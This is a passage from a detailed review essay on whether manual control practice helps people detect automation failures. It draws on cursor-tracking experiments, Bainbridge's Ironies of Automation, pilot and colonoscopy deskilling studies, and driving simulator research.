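Obscuring the character slowed people more when they were monitoring than when they were not. The complicated response slowed them equally in both cases. Micalizzi's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports the same pattern. Monitoring for failures therefore seems to use perceptual attention but not to interfere with organising a response.

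The reasoning is partly circular, because Micalizzi and Wickens assumed that monitoring places heavy demands on perception and used the experiment partly to validate the memory task as a measure of those demands. The result is consistent with both assumptions but can't establish either one independently of the other. The comparison also didn't include anyone in manual control, so it helps explain why monitoring is not restful but doesn't show whether controllers detect more failures than monitors.

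### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Manual task | Failure | What monitors watched | Faster role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Tracking along one axis | Sudden change in how the system responded | A display controlled by someone who adapted | Controlling |
| Ephrath and Curry | Landing an aircraft, one or two axes by hand | Gradual displacement from the flight path | An autopilot that did not adapt | Monitoring |
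| Wickens and Kessel | Moving a cursor in two dimensions | Sudden change in how the system responded | An autopilot that did not adapt | Controlling |

The number of axes alone doesn't explain the pattern. Wickens and Kessel noted that Young had used one axis and Ephrath two, but their own students tracked in two dimensions and still detected failures faster when they were in control. Two dimensions may be easier on a screen with one cursor than in a cockpit, where a pilot must gather flight path information from several instruments. Gawron summarized the results as showing that monitors did better when the manual task was complex and controllers did better when it was simpler.

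Both sides have evidence against workload as the main cause, which weakens the idea that complexity matters because it raises workload. When Wickens and Kessel added a side task to their cursor experiment, controllers still had an advantage over monitors. Ephrath and Curry found an effect of role, controlling or monitoring, that they could separate from workload. The side task may have been too light to reproduce the strain of landing by hand in gusts, but anyone who argues this has to say how much workload would be enough.

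The type of failure fits the results better. Unlike the cursor failure, Ephrath's gradual displacement gave pilots no proprioceptive cue, which explains why those flying manually had no advantage. The missing cue doesn't fully explain why they did worse than monitors. Their own corrections may have hidden the drift, while an autopilot that didn't adapt left it visible.

None of these experiments varied only the type of failure. They also differed in their participants, displays and equipment, any of which could have contributed to the results. A good test would have the same people control and monitor one system, with some failures that change its response to the stick and others that slowly push it off course. If the explanation is right, people should detect the first kind faster when controlling and the second kind faster when monitoring.

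The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because people missed more failures when they were in control in both Ephrath and Curry's experiment and the 1977 cursor experiment. The two experiments disagreed on detection speed. The exception is the 1980 study, in which controllers were more accurate than monitors, and none of the proposed explanations clearly accounts for why its result differed from the 1977 one.

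Controllers can also detect more failures than monitors when physical feedback plays little part. Gawron summarises work by Parasuraman and colleagues, published in 1996, in which participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while either looking after the engine gauges themselves or monitoring an automated system that did so. They detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they looked after the gauges and fewer than 40 percent when the automated system did. Engine gauges give no physical feedback, so the difference may have arisen because participants paid them less attention once automation was in charge.

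That possibility matters more in a car than in the cursor experiment. Wickens and Kessel's students expected a failure about every 30 seconds and never watched for more than two and a half minutes at a time. A Level 2 driver may go months without a serious failure, and so has good reason to stop looking for one. The laboratory monitors probably did better than drivers would, and their slower responses probably didn't come from boredom or too much trust in the autopilot.

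A sudden change in how a car responds to the steering wheel resembles the cursor failure, and a driver with both hands on the wheel might well feel it before one who is only monitoring. A car that drifts gradually out of its lane because the automation has misread the markings is closer to Ephrath and Curry's displaced aircraft, so a monitoring driver may be at no disadvantage, provided they are paying attention.

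The students in the 1977 experiment all practised both controlling and monitoring, so Wickens and Kessel expected controllers to have an even larger advantage if different people took each role.

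## The experiment on transfer between controlling and monitoring

Kessel and Wickens tested that expectation in 1978 by giving the two roles to different people. One group steered for the first half of the experiment and monitored for the second, another did the reverse, and a third only monitored. The paper appears in the proceedings of NASA's *Fourteenth Annual Conference on Manual Control*, and a journal article followed in 1982.

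### Six days at a small screen

The participants were right-handed male university students, who earned $2.50 an hour and could earn more by detecting failures well. There were sixteen of them according to the paper's abstract, but eighteen according to its method section. Eighteen is almost certainly right, because it divides evenly into three groups and matches the number in the 1982 article. The main statistical tests also have 10 degrees of freedom, as expected for two groups of six people (12 − 2).

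The tracking task closely resembled the one in the earlier five-person study. The target's movement along each axis combined two slow waves, one repeating every 20 seconds and the other every 12.5, so people could partly anticipate it. The display took up about 1.5 degrees of the visual field, or roughly 3 cm on a screen a little over a metre away.

The failures were the same too. Control engineers would write the mixture of speed control and acceleration control as

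(1 − *a*)/*s* + *a*/*s*²

Dividing by *s* means adding up over time. The first term adds up the stick's position once, so holding the stick to one side moves the cursor at a steady speed. The second adds it up twice, so holding the stick there makes the cursor accelerate. A failure raised *a* from 0.3 to 0.9.

Suppose a student pushes the stick one unit to the right, holds it for a second and lets it spring back to the centre. Normally the cursor starts at 0.7 units per second, speeds up to 1.0, and drops to 0.3 when the student lets go. After a failure it starts at only 0.1, still reaches 1.0, and drops only to 0.9 on release, so the student has to push the other way to stop it. Because the cursor is now slower to start and harder to stop, the student has to act earlier to steer it well.

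Each three-day session began with a training day. People steered the cursor, or watched the autopilot steer it, in both its normal and failed states, and then practised detecting the change. On each of the next two days they did fifteen trials. As in the 1977 study, each trial lasted 150 seconds and had about five failures, so each person encountered about 75 failures a day. Ten of the fifteen trials included the side task from that study. After every trial, people received feedback on how well they had detected the failures.

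### One score for speed and accuracy

Kessel and Wickens mostly compared the groups on a combined score, ten times the area minus the latency. A student with an area of 0.90 and a latency of 3.0 seconds scores 9.0 − 3.0 = 6.0. If practice raises the area to 0.93 and cuts the latency to 2.7 seconds, the score rises to 6.6, with accuracy and speed each contributing half of the gain. A student who guesses, which gives an area of 0.5, and takes five seconds scores zero.

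They multiplied the area by ten because latencies varied about ten times as much as areas did. The relative weight of speed and accuracy therefore reflects how much these students differed from one another, not how much a second matters to someone in a moving car.

### What each comparison found

In the table, F measures the difference between two sets of scores relative to the ordinary variation among people, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if there were no real difference. All figures are for the combined score.

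| Question | Who was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do controllers detect failures better than monitors when both are new to the task? | Control-first group in session 1, monitoring-first group in session 1 | Controllers better, F(1,10) = 18.4 |
| Do they still do so after practice in the other role? | Monitoring-first group in session 2, control-first group in session 2 | Controllers better, F(1,10) = 6.76 |
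| Does control help later monitoring? | Control-first group in session 2, monitoring-first group in session 1 | Better after control, F(1,10) = 5.19, p < .05 |
| Does monitoring help later monitoring? | Monitoring-throughout group in session 2 and in session 1 | No reliable difference |
| Does monitoring help later control? | Monitoring-first group in session 2, control-first group in session 1 | No reliable difference overall |

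In the first comparison, controllers were better on both parts of the score, latency (F(1,10) = 13.66, p < .01) and accuracy (F(1,10) = 15.55, p < .01). This result is clearer than that of the 1977 study, in which controllers were faster but missed more failures. The paper gives p < .001 for the combined score, but an F of 18.4 with these degrees of freedom corresponds to a p of about .002, an error that doesn't affect the conclusion.

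Controllers' lead over monitors was roughly five times as large as in the 1977 study. Monitors scored almost exactly the same in both studies, so the larger lead came from controllers performing better.

The third comparison matters most for drivers. People who had spent three days controlling the cursor then monitored it better than people who were monitoring for the first time. Both groups had the same practice as monitors, a single training day. The group that monitored throughout did not improve, so Kessel and Wickens thought familiarity with the laboratory was an unlikely explanation.

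In the last comparison, people who had already monitored for three days were much better at detecting failures while steering on the first test day than people with no earlier practice. By the second day, the two groups were level. Kessel and Wickens called this a small and transient benefit, but the 1978 and 1982 abstracts both simplify the result to "no transfer".

Even a transient benefit might be worth having for someone who has only ever supervised automated cars and suddenly has to steer through a fault, because that driver has no second day to practise. But the first test day in the experiment came after a whole day of training in control, so we can't use the result to judge how people would do in their first few minutes at the wheel.

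### How much weight the transfer result can bear

The result is only just statistically significant, with an F of 5.19 (p of about 0.046) against a threshold of 4.96 for the usual 0.05 level. A 95 percent confidence interval for the benefit runs from about 2 percent of the observed difference to nearly twice that difference. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that practice at controlling helps, but very little evidence of how much. The paper shows the group averages only as points on graphs, with a latency scale marked from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, so the differences in latency were probably a second or less.

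A bigger problem is that the paper never directly compares the control-first group with the monitoring-throughout group. We need that comparison because the two groups had equal time in the laboratory. The paper reports that the control-first group monitored reliably better than first-time monitors, and that the monitoring-throughout group did not reliably improve. Those results don't show that the control-first group was reliably better than the monitoring-throughout group in the second session.

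An invented example shows how the two comparisons could give different results. First-time monitors score 6.0 on average, the control-first group scores 6.8 when it monitors, and the monitoring-throughout group scores 6.3 in its second session. Suppose the standard error of each difference between groups is 0.35. The gap of 0.8 between the control-first group and the first-time monitors is significant (p of about 0.045). The gap of 0.5 between the control-first and monitoring-throughout groups isn't (p of about 0.18), and the gain of 0.3 in the monitoring-throughout group could easily go undetected. The data would not show that control is the better kind of practice, even though it might be.

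Kessel and Wickens could also have used a larger comparison group. Two groups, twelve people in total, monitored for the first time in the first session, but the 10 degrees of freedom imply that the comparison included only six of them.

The monitoring-throughout group's failure to improve is also a little odd, because people clearly could get better at monitoring by practising it. In the main transfer test, both groups improved from the first test day to the second (F(1,10) = 14.77). Perhaps the monitoring-throughout group had learned all it could by the end of the first session. Or perhaps its members were bored with the task by the fifth day, which could have cancelled out a benefit from familiarity. The control-first group had less reason to be bored, because it had a new role in its second session. The bonus for good detection may have helped keep everyone trying, but confirming this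 would require a measure of motivation.

Kessel and Wickens don't say in the conference paper how they assigned students to groups, and nobody took a monitoring test before the experiment. With six people in a group, one or two unusually observant students could noticeably shift the average. Random assignment would make such an imbalance a matter of chance, which the p value accounts for, but would not prevent it.

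Despite these weaknesses, I think the result is more likely true than not for this task, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Kessel and Wickens predicted the direction beforehand, and the benefit on their graphs was considerably larger than either the change in the group that monitored throughout or the benefit of monitoring for later control.

### Why control might help monitoring but not the reverse

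Kessel and Wickens argued that people form largely separate internal models for controlling and monitoring. If so, someone who has only monitored has to learn from scratch how their hand movements affect the cursor when they start using the stick.

Another paper in the NASA volume gives this some indirect support, although it deals with steering rather than failure detection. Lancraft and Kleinman tried to match data on human tracking with a mathematical model of a person at the controls. The model could match the data without any information about its own stick movements when the stick set speed, but when the stick set acceleration, it needed that information to match the data well using one standard group of settings. The cursor failure moved the system from mostly speed control to nearly pure acceleration control, so knowledge of one's own movements may become useful when the failure begins.

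That knowledge doesn't have to come from the muscles. In the same volume, Jaeger, Agarwal and Gottlieb describe an experiment in which four people moved a dot with a foot pedal. The computer sometimes reversed the dot's direction so that they would make mistakes. Vibrating the tendons at the ankle, which disturbs the sense of movement, slowed people's ordinary reactions but not their corrections of their own errors. Jaeger and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain can correct a movement through a central pathway. If people steering a cursor also rely on a record of the commands they sent to their hand, that would help explain why a joystick without resistance didn't make detection worse. Someone who only monitors sends no such commands, so they have no such record to learn from.

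Kessel and Wickens's explanation for the controllers' larger lead fits their own transfer data less well. They suggested that learning to monitor had interfered with learning to control in the 1977 study, where everyone did both jobs. Students had supposedly relied on visual cues from monitoring when what they saw conflicted with what they felt. If so, three days of monitoring should have hindered the monitoring-first group when it switched to controlling, but its members started out ahead of beginners.

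Interference may occur only when people alternate between roles. The 1978 controllers may also have done better because they spent three days on one role, or because they happened to be better at it. The comparison with 1977 involves five people in one study and six in the other, and its result (t(9) = 2.18) is significant at the 0.05 level only in a one-sided test.

The claim that transfer runs in only one direction also depends on a failure to find an effect. With six people in each group, a real difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large, would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. Monitoring could have a lasting benefit for later control that an experiment this small would usually miss.

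### Did experienced monitors look for something different?

In 1982, Kessel and Wickens went further, saying that monitors with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues from monitors without it. The scores in the 1978 paper cannot establish this, because people could also get better at detecting failures by judging the same cues more precisely or paying closer attention to them.

In their 1977 study, Wickens and Kessel looked for the best predictors of a quick response. Doing the same for two groups of monitors would give more direct evidence of which cues each group uses. If response times followed the size of the error in one group and the cursor's speed after each correction in the other, the groups would probably be using different cues. Even this evidence would be correlational, since the size and speed of the error tend to rise together after a failure.

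Overshoot is a reasonable guess for the cue. People who have controlled the failed cursor know that it keeps moving after the stick returns to the centre. When they later watch the autopilot, they may look for corrections that carry the cursor too far, while people who have never steered may wait for the error to grow large. If this is right, instructors might achieve much of the benefit of manual practice by telling people to watch for overshoot. No group received such advice, so we can't conclude from the experiment that manual practice is the only or quickest way to learn the cue.

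The side task did not harm monitoring in the first session, but it harmed monitoring substantially in the second, about as much as it harmed control. People may have learned to monitor in a way that was more effective but took more attention. However, the paper describes this effect for people who monitored in the second session in general, apparently including those who had never steered, so manual practice may not be the cause.

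The drop also limits the transfer result, because the significant test covers only trials without a side task. The side task impaired second-session monitors but not first-time monitors, so the advantage from manual practice presumably shrank when people had something else to do. Manual experience may therefore help less when a driver is talking on the phone while the car steers itself.

Kessel and Wickens inferred people's internal models from detection scores rather than measuring them. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* describes an attempt by Jagacinski and Miller (1978) to measure the internal model, using a control task simple enough to reveal what a person expected the system to do. People's models were inaccurate but changed in an orderly way with practice. This supports the idea that practice at controlling a system shapes what a person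 expects of it, though the simplicity of the task limits how widely the finding applies. The finding also does not show whether those expectations persist when a person switches from controlling to monitoring.

### Has anyone repeated it?

The 1982 article seems to report the 1978 experiment more fully, since it has the same number of participants, kind of display and pattern of results, so it probably isn't a replication. Gawron writes that the 1978 and 1982 studies "repeatedly" found slower detection by monitors. Other experiments from the same laboratory support that finding, but they don't repeat the test of transfer. The 1980 study compared different side tasks, and Micalizzi's participants all monitored. Within this line of work, the evidence that control improves later monitoring comes from one experiment.

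### From the cursor to the car

The closest match on the road would be a sudden change in how a car responds to steering while the automation is driving. For example, a tyre may lose pressure, and the car may begin to overshoot each time the automation corrects its position. Someone who has steered a lot by hand might recognise the overshoot as wrong before the car leaves its lane.

The practice that helped the students included far more failures and feedback than ordinary driving does. By the time they began to monitor, the control-first group had steered through about 150 failures on the test days alone, with feedback after every trial. They had learned how the cursor behaved both when it worked and when it failed. Most drivers with ten years' experience have felt very few steering faults, and they got no score for how quickly they noticed them.

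Failures alone don't explain the benefit, because the group that monitored throughout experienced just as many and did not improve. But the benefit may require both control and failures. Testing this would require a group that first practised controlling a cursor that never failed and then monitored one that did. The experiment didn't include such a group, which would also have been the best laboratory stand-in for an experienced driver.

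The control-first group took its monitoring tests two and three days after it last steered, whereas a Level 2 driver may have done most of their manual driving years ago, in a car that handled differently. The experiment did not test how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over from one vehicle to another. It also did not test whether women, older people or experienced drivers would benefit as much as the few male students who took part.

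Drivers of automated vehicles also have to monitor a system that makes decisions. The autopilot in the experiment followed a target with a fixed rule, a short delay and a little random error, so there was little to learn about it. Gawron describes four experiments by K. L. Kessel (1986), apparently a different researcher, that used a simple collision-avoidance game. She concluded that automation made people perform worse because they had to predict and adapt to what it did. Years of manual driving give a driver little practice at predicting what a particular car's software will do.

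If the car instead fails to detect a pedestrian crossing the road ahead, its dynamics don't change, and the driver has to judge when it should have started braking. At 50 km/h, a gentle stop at 3 m/s² takes about 32 metres and an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes about 12. A driver who expects a gentle stop can realise that something is wrong if the car hasn't started braking when the pedestrian is 32 metres away. They then have about 1.4 seconds to move a foot to the brake and press it before it is too late even for an emergency stop. A driver who has no clear idea of when braking should begin may spend that time waiting to see what the car does.

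The cursor experiment suggests that people can use what they learned by controlling a system when they later monitor it, which is slight evidence that manual driving experience might help people detect failures in automated vehicles. But the students knew exactly where to look and expected frequent failures. The driver has to notice the pedestrian first, perhaps after an hour in which the car has braked for everyone, and knowing how long the car takes to stop doesn't help a driver who is looking somewhere else.

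## Evidence from cockpits and control rooms

The students in the cursor experiment watched one thing, which failed about every 30 seconds. Plant operators and airline pilots watch dozens of instruments that nearly always read normally. If manual practice still helped under those conditions, that would be stronger evidence that it could help drivers, who also have many places to look and very few failures to find.

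### Learning a plant by watching it run

In 1975 Brigham and Laios published an experiment on what people learn by watching an automatic controller. Participants had to control a "leaky cans" apparatus, presumably a series of vessels that liquid runs through. Umbers (1976), in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*, describes the kinds of help Brigham and Laios compared: a view of what was happening inside the plant, instructions about how it worked, a chart of its past behaviour, and the record of an automatic controller running it.

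People who had both the inside view and the instructions did best, and even outperformed the automatic controller. The chart made practically no difference. People who had observed the automatic controller did almost as well as the best group while they kept to the path the controller had taken, but their performance got worse once they left it. They seemed to lack an internal model that worked outside a narrow range of conditions.

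Suppose an automatic controller always raises the level in a tank from 20 cm to 60 cm by opening a valve fully for 40 seconds and then half closing it. Someone who has watched this many times can copy it. But if they take over when the level is already 45 cm, they may well overfill the tank, because they have never seen how long to leave the valve open from that level.

A failure usually takes a plant off its normal path, so knowing only that path is not enough when the operator has to take over. It might still be enough for detecting the failure, because a person who knows the normal path can notice a departure from it without knowing how to correct it. Brigham and Laios measured control, not detection, so their result is evidence about whether monitoring prepares people to control a plant. They also varied the information people had rather than giving equal amounts of practice at controlling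 and watching, so the experiment cannot show that manual practice is better than watching.

Other experiments that Umbers reviews suggest what manual practice adds. Kragt and Landeweerd (1974) had people regulate the temperature of an air mixer. Beginners followed the current temperature closely and kept overshooting and undershooting. Later they closed the valve, waited, opened it fully, waited again and made one small correction. They had begun to act on predictions. Someone monitoring the plant also needs predictions, to notice when it behaves differently.

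Explaining how a system works had mixed effects on people's skill. In Crossman and Cooke's 1962 experiment with a water bath, people who received a scientific account of the apparatus did much worse than those who received none. But Attwood (1970) found that paper-machine operators could improve if someone taught them about the system and showed them how the plant responded. Umbers suggests that trainees benefit from information about the key features of a process, so hands-on practice may not be the only way to learn how a process normally behaves.

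Skill learned on one plant may not help much on another. Crossman observed in 1960 that operators had to relearn when they moved to a new process. West and Clark (1974) found that operators with five years' experience of a distillation column at first controlled it in the same fixed way whichever display they used, and adapted only gradually. Driving skill should transfer better, because two cars have more in common than two chemical processes, but a driver may need a similar period of adjustment to a car whose automation brakes or corners in an unfamiliar way.

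Spencer's 1962 study of a liquid-washing plant was inconclusive. Operators differed from one another only when conditions were abnormal, which prevented a proper investigation. Research on drivers has the same problem, as experience could matter most in the situations that are hardest for researchers to observe.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known argument that people who supervise automation need manual skill. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. At that point the plant probably needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled than average, yet monitoring gives them no practice.

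An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. A former expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may therefore have become a novice again.

Bainbridge saw that lack of practice could harm failure detection as well as control. If an out-of-practice operator takes over and the output starts to swing, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their actions. A driver who has hardly steered for a year could have the same difficulty when taking over a car that weaves slightly.

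Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops through use and feedback on the results, and people recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen with driving if people who learned in ordinary cars are replaced by people who have supervised automation from the start.

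These are reasons to expect manual experience to help, but Bainbridge offered no experiment that measured the benefit. She took the contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators from a 1974 collection edited by Edwards and Lees, and cited neither Brigham and Laios nor the cursor experiment. The cursor result provides a little of the missing evidence, and her argument gives some reason to think the result applies beyond that experiment.

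Part of her argument also implies that manual skill alone cannot be enough to detect failures. Citing Mackworth's studies of vigilance, she wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. Manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they watch to control the plant, but may be as poor as anyone else at noticing changes in other variables. By the same reasoning, years of steering would train a driver to notice a drift across the lane, but not necessarily a warning symbol in a corner of the dashboard.

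Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Trainees can use pictures of a control panel to learn faults that are visible in its steady appearance, but they need a simulator that shows changes over time to learn to recognise those changes. A car's drift is a change over time, so photographs of faulty lane-keeping would be poor practice.

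*The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to her point that supervisors cannot really be unskilled in monitoring. But monitoring and manual control may be different skills, and experiments with simulated cockpits have had mixed results on whether skill in one produces skill in the other.

### Malfunctions on the engine gauges

In Parasuraman and colleagues' engine-gauge experiment, people who were also tracking a target detected 70 percent of malfunctions under manual control and fewer than 40 percent under automation. Gawron adds that the figure for pilots was under 60 percent.

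The drop from 70 percent reflects what people were doing at the time rather than what they had practised before. The pilots' figure is more relevant to past practice. They apparently did better than the other participants under automation, possibly because of their flying experience. But pilots also learn to scan instruments and supervise autopilots, and airlines and air forces select them, so we can't attribute the difference to hand-flying alone. Even with these advantages, pilots using automation caught a smaller share of malfunctions than the other participants did when they looked after the gauges themselves.

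An earlier experiment suggests that people missed malfunctions because they had stopped looking for them, rather than because they couldn't recognise them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer failures when reliability was constant, which the researchers attributed to complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation, so they could recognise a malfunction. If the problem was where they directed their attention, more practice at handling the gauges might not have helped.

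Sharma and Singh tested this by varying the amount of manual training people received before a flight simulation task and the reliability of the automation. They found no benefit from extended manual training.

This null result deserves as much weight as the positive one from the cursor experiment, but the two trials made different comparisons. Kessel and Wickens compared people who had controlled the system with people who never had, while Sharma and Singh compared longer and shorter periods of manual training. Suppose people detect 50 percent of malfunctions with no manual practice, 65 percent after ten minutes of it and 66 percent after an hour. A trial comparing ten minutes with an hour would probably not detect a difference, even though the first ten minutes had raised the detection rate by 15 percentage points.

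Studies of novice and experienced drivers also compare less manual practice with more, since even a driver who passed the test last month has steered by hand for many hours. In that respect, the null result is closer to the question about drivers than the cursor result is. If most of the benefit comes early, learner drivers may already have it when they take their test, and another ten years of driving may add little.

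The kind of failure may also explain the difference. When the cursor failed, it responded differently to the stick, and people could learn what that looked like by practicing with the stick. An engine gauge that strays out of range looks the same whether someone has corrected it many times or only read the instructions. People have less to learn about such a failure from manual practice, so a null result with gauges doesn't rule out a benefit for detecting a steering fault. It does make a benefit less likely for failures that a driver could identify at once by looking in the right place, such as a car that isn't slowing for a red light.

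Two other experiments from the same group, at Banaras Hindu University in India, are easy to confuse with this test. Singh, Sharma and Singh (2005) mainly studied workload in *Effect of Training on Workload in Flight Simulation Task Performance*, though they also put 30 undergraduates in two training groups and gave them ten seconds to detect each automation malfunction. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, so their groups differed in how much practice they had at supervising it, not at manual control. They found more complacency when the automation's reliability was high and constant.

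Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This fits the 1993 finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. A Level 2 driver should have nothing else to do either, but a phone or a conversation can compete for attention as the tracking task did in the 1993 study.

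Professional flying experience does not guarantee that pilots will quickly detect silent failures of a real autopilot. Gawron describes a 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues of autopilot failures during simulated final approaches. In some failures, the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft. In others, it steered slowly off course, at a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of the 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft (18 percent), but only 5 of the 216 in which it steered off course (2 percent). Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped controlling the aircraft and 7.2 seconds to notice that it was steering off course.

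When an autopilot fails by doing nothing, pilots have little to notice until the aircraft should change course. Lane-keeping that stops working without warning on a straight road would be similar. At 110 km/h, a car travels nearly half a kilometre in 15.7 seconds, and the road may well have curved by then. Drivers should usually get a cue earlier than pilots, because cars drift and roads bend sooner than aircraft wander off course, but drivers also have much less room for error.

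Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 24 pilots with 290 to 10,000 flying hours. The pilots responded to a sudden roll in 1.1 to 4.9 seconds, but took 12.7 to 263 seconds to respond to a slow drift in the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level. Gawron relates these times to how obvious each failure was, not to flying hours. When the pitch changed slowly, at 0.2 degrees per second, one pilot responded after only a third of a second, when the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree. That pilot was presumably already using the controls for another reason, so the response time probably doesn't show how quickly they detected the failure.

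### Help that leaves people something to do

Automation can take over diagnosis as well as control. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) studied this in two experiments with maritime students, which Gawron summarises. In the first, 39 students diagnosed disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms made them check the automated systems more often but solve problems more slowly, partly because they dealt with them one at a time.

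In the second experiment, 30 students used one of two support systems. The interactive one required them to enter values from the parts of the system that showed a disturbance, while the fully automated one made the diagnosis by itself. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automated system took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters removed the support, students who had used the interactive system approached problems in a more structured way.

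Because the students practised with different support and then worked without any, this second experiment, like a transfer trial, can show whether past activity affects later performance. But the skill was diagnosis, and entering values is very different from steering a ship. A structured approach also does not guarantee a correct answer.

Leaving people part of the work does not always prepare them better for a failure of the automation. Lorenz and colleagues found that when their automation failed, people's fault identification slowed more at a medium level of automation than at a high one. While the highly automated system was working, it carried out the recovery, and people used the time this saved to examine the fault. This finding runs against the usual assumption, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, that a medium degree of automation is the best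 compromise because it reduces workload while preserving manual skill and awareness of the situation.

The two results are compatible if people learn from working with information about the fault, whether or not they also operate the controls. Kerstholt and Passenier's interactive system made students look up the relevant values, and Lorenz's more automated system gave people time to look them up. If the same is true in cars, steering would help drivers learn to detect obstacles that the automation misses only by making them look at the road ahead.

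### What fades after years of automation

Even if manual practice makes someone a better monitor, the benefit may not last through years of relying on automation. Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots used, graded their performance on routine and unusual flights, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

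The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental work of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument system had failed.

Bainbridge expected both manual and cognitive skills to fade, but these pilots' hand-flying held up better than she might have predicted. If drivers are similar, someone who has used Level 2 automation for years could still steer competently on a test track yet be slow to notice that something was wrong on the road. A driving test that measured only steering would not detect that slowness. Drivers' steering might not hold up as well as pilots' hand-flying, though, because most drivers never have the regular simulator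 checks that airline pilots do.

The study cannot show that automation caused the pilots' difficulties. Casner and colleagues controlled how much automation the pilots used in the simulator, but not how much they had used during their careers. They had no matched group of pilots who had flown by hand throughout their careers, and no scores from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft. Performance on the mental tasks was related to how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying, so Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep these skills if they stay engaged in supervising. But pilots whose minds wander more may differ in other ways too. A trial that randomly assigned some pilots to several months of extra hand-flying, then tested how often all the pilots missed failures, would give much better evidence about cause.

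Pilots may never have learned some of these skills. Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, argues that flying once depended on physical skill and is now mainly cognitive, but training has not kept up. On that view, a pilot who misses a failure may need a better understanding of the aircraft's systems more than extra hours of hand-flying.

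A recent study from medicine gives more direct evidence that skill in noticing things can decline. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after it (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

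The doctors guided the instrument by hand with or without the software, which helped only with the visual search. So if their skill did decline, regular manual control did not prevent it. Similarly, the pilots could still fly well by hand but seemed to get worse at recognising a failed instrument.

This was a comparison of two periods, not a randomised trial of exposure to the software, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. The number of adenomas present was also unknown, so doctors may have found fewer in the second period because patients had fewer, not because the doctors had got worse. A simulator study of drivers can avoid that uncertainty because the experimenter decides how many failures occur.

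Drivers could easily adopt Bainbridge's suggestion of a little manual control in every shift. A commuter could switch off the automation one day a week. Driving in traffic, unlike driving on an empty road, would give the commuter practice in looking for hazards as well as steering. We can only guess how often drivers would need to do this, because researchers did not vary how often the pilots or doctors practiced manually.

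## Experienced and novice drivers facing unannounced failures

In a driving simulator, experimenters can make an automated car fail without warning and compare how quickly experienced drivers and novices respond. In *Back to the future*, Young and Stanton (2007) measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked under two levels of automation. *I thought you were driving!*, a chapter of their book *Driving Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment. It calls the groups learners and experienced drivers and identifies the emergency as an automation failure.

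The drivers took much longer to brake than people had in earlier studies of manual driving. Other researchers have since quoted the increase as 1 to 1.5 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels roughly 30 to 45 metres in that time.

The article's abstract doesn't mention a difference between skilled and unskilled drivers. The study may still have found one, but the abstract would probably have mentioned it if years of driving experience had largely prevented the delay.

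The main weakness is that the manual figures came from other studies, and reaction times can differ greatly between studies for reasons unrelated to automation. In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) brought together five simulator experiments in which a vehicle suddenly braked in front of someone driving manually.

| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | How hard it braked | Drivers | Average time to brake |
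|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 10 | 1.04 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.35 g | 48 | 1.82 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 20 | 2.18 s |
| 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 8 | 3.16 s |
| 5.0 s | 0.92 g | 46 | 3.32 s |

None of the drivers in the table were using automation, yet the slowest average response time is more than two seconds longer than the fastest. Drivers with a bigger gap mostly took longer to respond, presumably because they had time to. If Young and Stanton's drivers had a bigger gap than the manual drivers they were compared with, that may explain some of the increase in their response times.

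This doesn't undermine a comparison between the skilled and unskilled drivers, because both groups used the same simulator. But it would be hard to say whether automation slows experienced drivers less than novices without also testing both groups in manual driving.

### What makes a driver brake

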